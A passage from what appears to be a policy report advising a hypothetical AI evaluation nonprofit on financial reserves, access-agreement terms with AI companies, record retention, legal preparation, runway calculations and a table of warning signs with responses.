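Advisers often suggest that a nonprofit keep enough money to cover three to six months of spending, which would be $5 million to $10 million for the invented evaluator. The evaluator's freedom to spend the money matters as much as the amount. After the government suspended its licence, India's Centre for Policy Research could not spend foreign donations it already had in the bank, and even Harvard could not freely use most of its endowment.

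An evaluator should therefore build its reserve from unrestricted money, keep it at more than one bank, and check that it may spend it on lawyers, severance pay and rent. The hypothetical evaluator would need ten years to save $10 million if it set aside 5 percent of its income each year. It would do better to ask its main funder for a separate reserve grant. It should ask while it is still a charity, because the IRS might try to tax such a large payment after revoking its charitable status. The funder might reasonably object that $10 million would pay for 25 employees for a year.

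### Contract terms with AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows which terms the largest AI companies will accept. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored those models. The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication and made minor edits after reading their comments. Some earlier agreements had let companies review and approve METR's reports.

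In return, METR let companies redact non-public information, and it told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and has disclosed these compromises, which lets readers judge them.

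The companies could also withdraw unannounced. If one of the four had serious problems and withdrew before approving the release of any information, readers would have seen a report on three companies with no serious problems and would not have known that a fourth had taken part. METR probably needed this term to get the companies to join a pilot. In later agreements, an evaluator should at least ask for the right to name every company that started.

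An agreement should also say how long access continues after either side gives notice. If a full round of tests takes three weeks, 30 days' notice lets the evaluator finish. The same notice should apply when a company narrows access without ending it, since either change may prevent the evaluator from reaching a conclusion. Companies are likely to resist long notice periods close to a product launch, so an evaluator with little bargaining power might settle for the right to publish which tests it could not complete.

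The evaluator should keep copies of its results somewhere the company can't delete them. A law firm or a partner in another country could hold an encrypted copy, as long as the confidentiality agreement allows it. This protects the results if an account is closed, a server is seized or a supplier fails. It won't keep them from American investigators, because a court can generally order an organisation to produce records it controls, wherever it stores them.

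Finally, the agreement should cover government demands for the company's secrets from the evaluator. It should set a deadline for warning the company, allow the evaluator to obey a valid order without breaking the contract, and specify who pays the legal fees, which should be the company if it wants to contest the demand.

### Records and lawyers

An evaluator can limit the damage from a demand for documents by keeping fewer documents. It may lawfully delete routine messages under a written schedule until it can reasonably expect an investigation or lawsuit. Mintz advises foundations to be ready to stop deletion immediately at that point, which lawyers call a "legal hold". He also recommends avoiding needlessly provocative language in documents that investigators might later obtain, and warns against labelling ordinary messages as confidential legal advice, which makes an evaluator's real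 claims of privilege less believable.

Keeping less information also limits what hackers can steal. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had taken a key to public AI models and later searched its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

The evaluator should choose its lawyers before it needs them, because a tax examination, a congressional subpoena and a foreign-agent inquiry call for different specialists. It should also check its insurance, since some policies for directors and officers cover formal investigations but not the informal letters that often come first, and an insurer may refuse to pay if the evaluator reports a claim late. Mintz suggests that foundations give grantees extra resources for legal advice and cybersecurity. This may be the most useful funding they can offer an evaluator whose ordinary grants pay only for research.

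Evaluators should also prepare for the possibility that a higher court will undo an early victory. Mintz reports that Democracy Forward, a legal group, succeeded more than 400 times in trial courts against the Trump administration in 2025, but that higher courts, including the Supreme Court, suspended or reversed some rulings against it. An evaluator that wins back a grant should avoid making long-term hires with the money while an appeal is pending.

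### How long the invented evaluator could last

The invented evaluator spends $1.67 million a month. Suppose it also fights one government inquiry in court, at a cost of $2.25 million a year, or about $190,000 a month, while its individual donors keep giving $3 million a year. If the foundation leaves, the evaluator's remaining income is $500,000 a month, and it must draw about $1.35 million a month from its reserve. The table shows how many months the evaluator could keep operating, excluding severance pay.

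| Income lost | $5 million reserve | $10 million reserve | $10 million reserve, half the staff cut after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK contract | 11 months | 23 months | No limit |
| Foundation grant | 3.7 months | 7.4 months | 14 months |
| Both | 3.1 months | 6.2 months | 9.7 months |

The last column assumes that halving the staff also halves all other spending except legal fees. Rent and security costs would not fall that quickly, so those figures are optimistic.

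Legal fees make less difference than the lost grant. If the foundation left, a $10 million reserve would last 8.6 months without legal fees, just over a month longer than with them. The fees matter more if the evaluator loses only the UK contract, because the reserve would last 40 months without them but only 23 with them.

A $10 million reserve would last the evaluator through a case like Harvard's, which took about four and a half months to reach a first judgment, but not through 20 months of uncertainty like CEU's. Without its foundation's funding, the evaluator would need $27 million to last 20 months at full size, or about $13 million if it halved its staff after three months. A plan for shrinking would therefore reduce the reserve it needs by about $14 million. The board should decide in advance which tests the smaller organisation would keep running, since managers will find it harder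 to agree during a crisis.

### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| One funder supplies more than half the budget | Ask for a reserve grant and a long notice period, and look for other funders while relations are good |
| A foreign client asks for help influencing American policy | Stop that part of the work until a foreign-agent lawyer has reviewed the request |
| An official or an AI company publicly calls for an investigation | Save the statement, tell the board and ask a lawyer whether to stop deleting records |
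| A funder delays a payment or asks new questions about foreign ties | Answer fully, ask for a payment date in writing and prepare the plan for a smaller staff |
| The IRS asks about a form the evaluator has filed | Have a tax lawyer check the answer and recent returns, because Marquez notes that a compliance check can lead to an audit |
| A bank or cloud supplier threatens to close an account | Move essential payments and data to the second supplier |
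| An AI company narrows access or demands more redactions | Record what changed, invoke the notice clause and publish how it limits the findings |
| A subpoena or other formal demand for documents arrives | Preserve all relevant records that day, call the lawyer and insurer, and warn affected companies as the contracts require |
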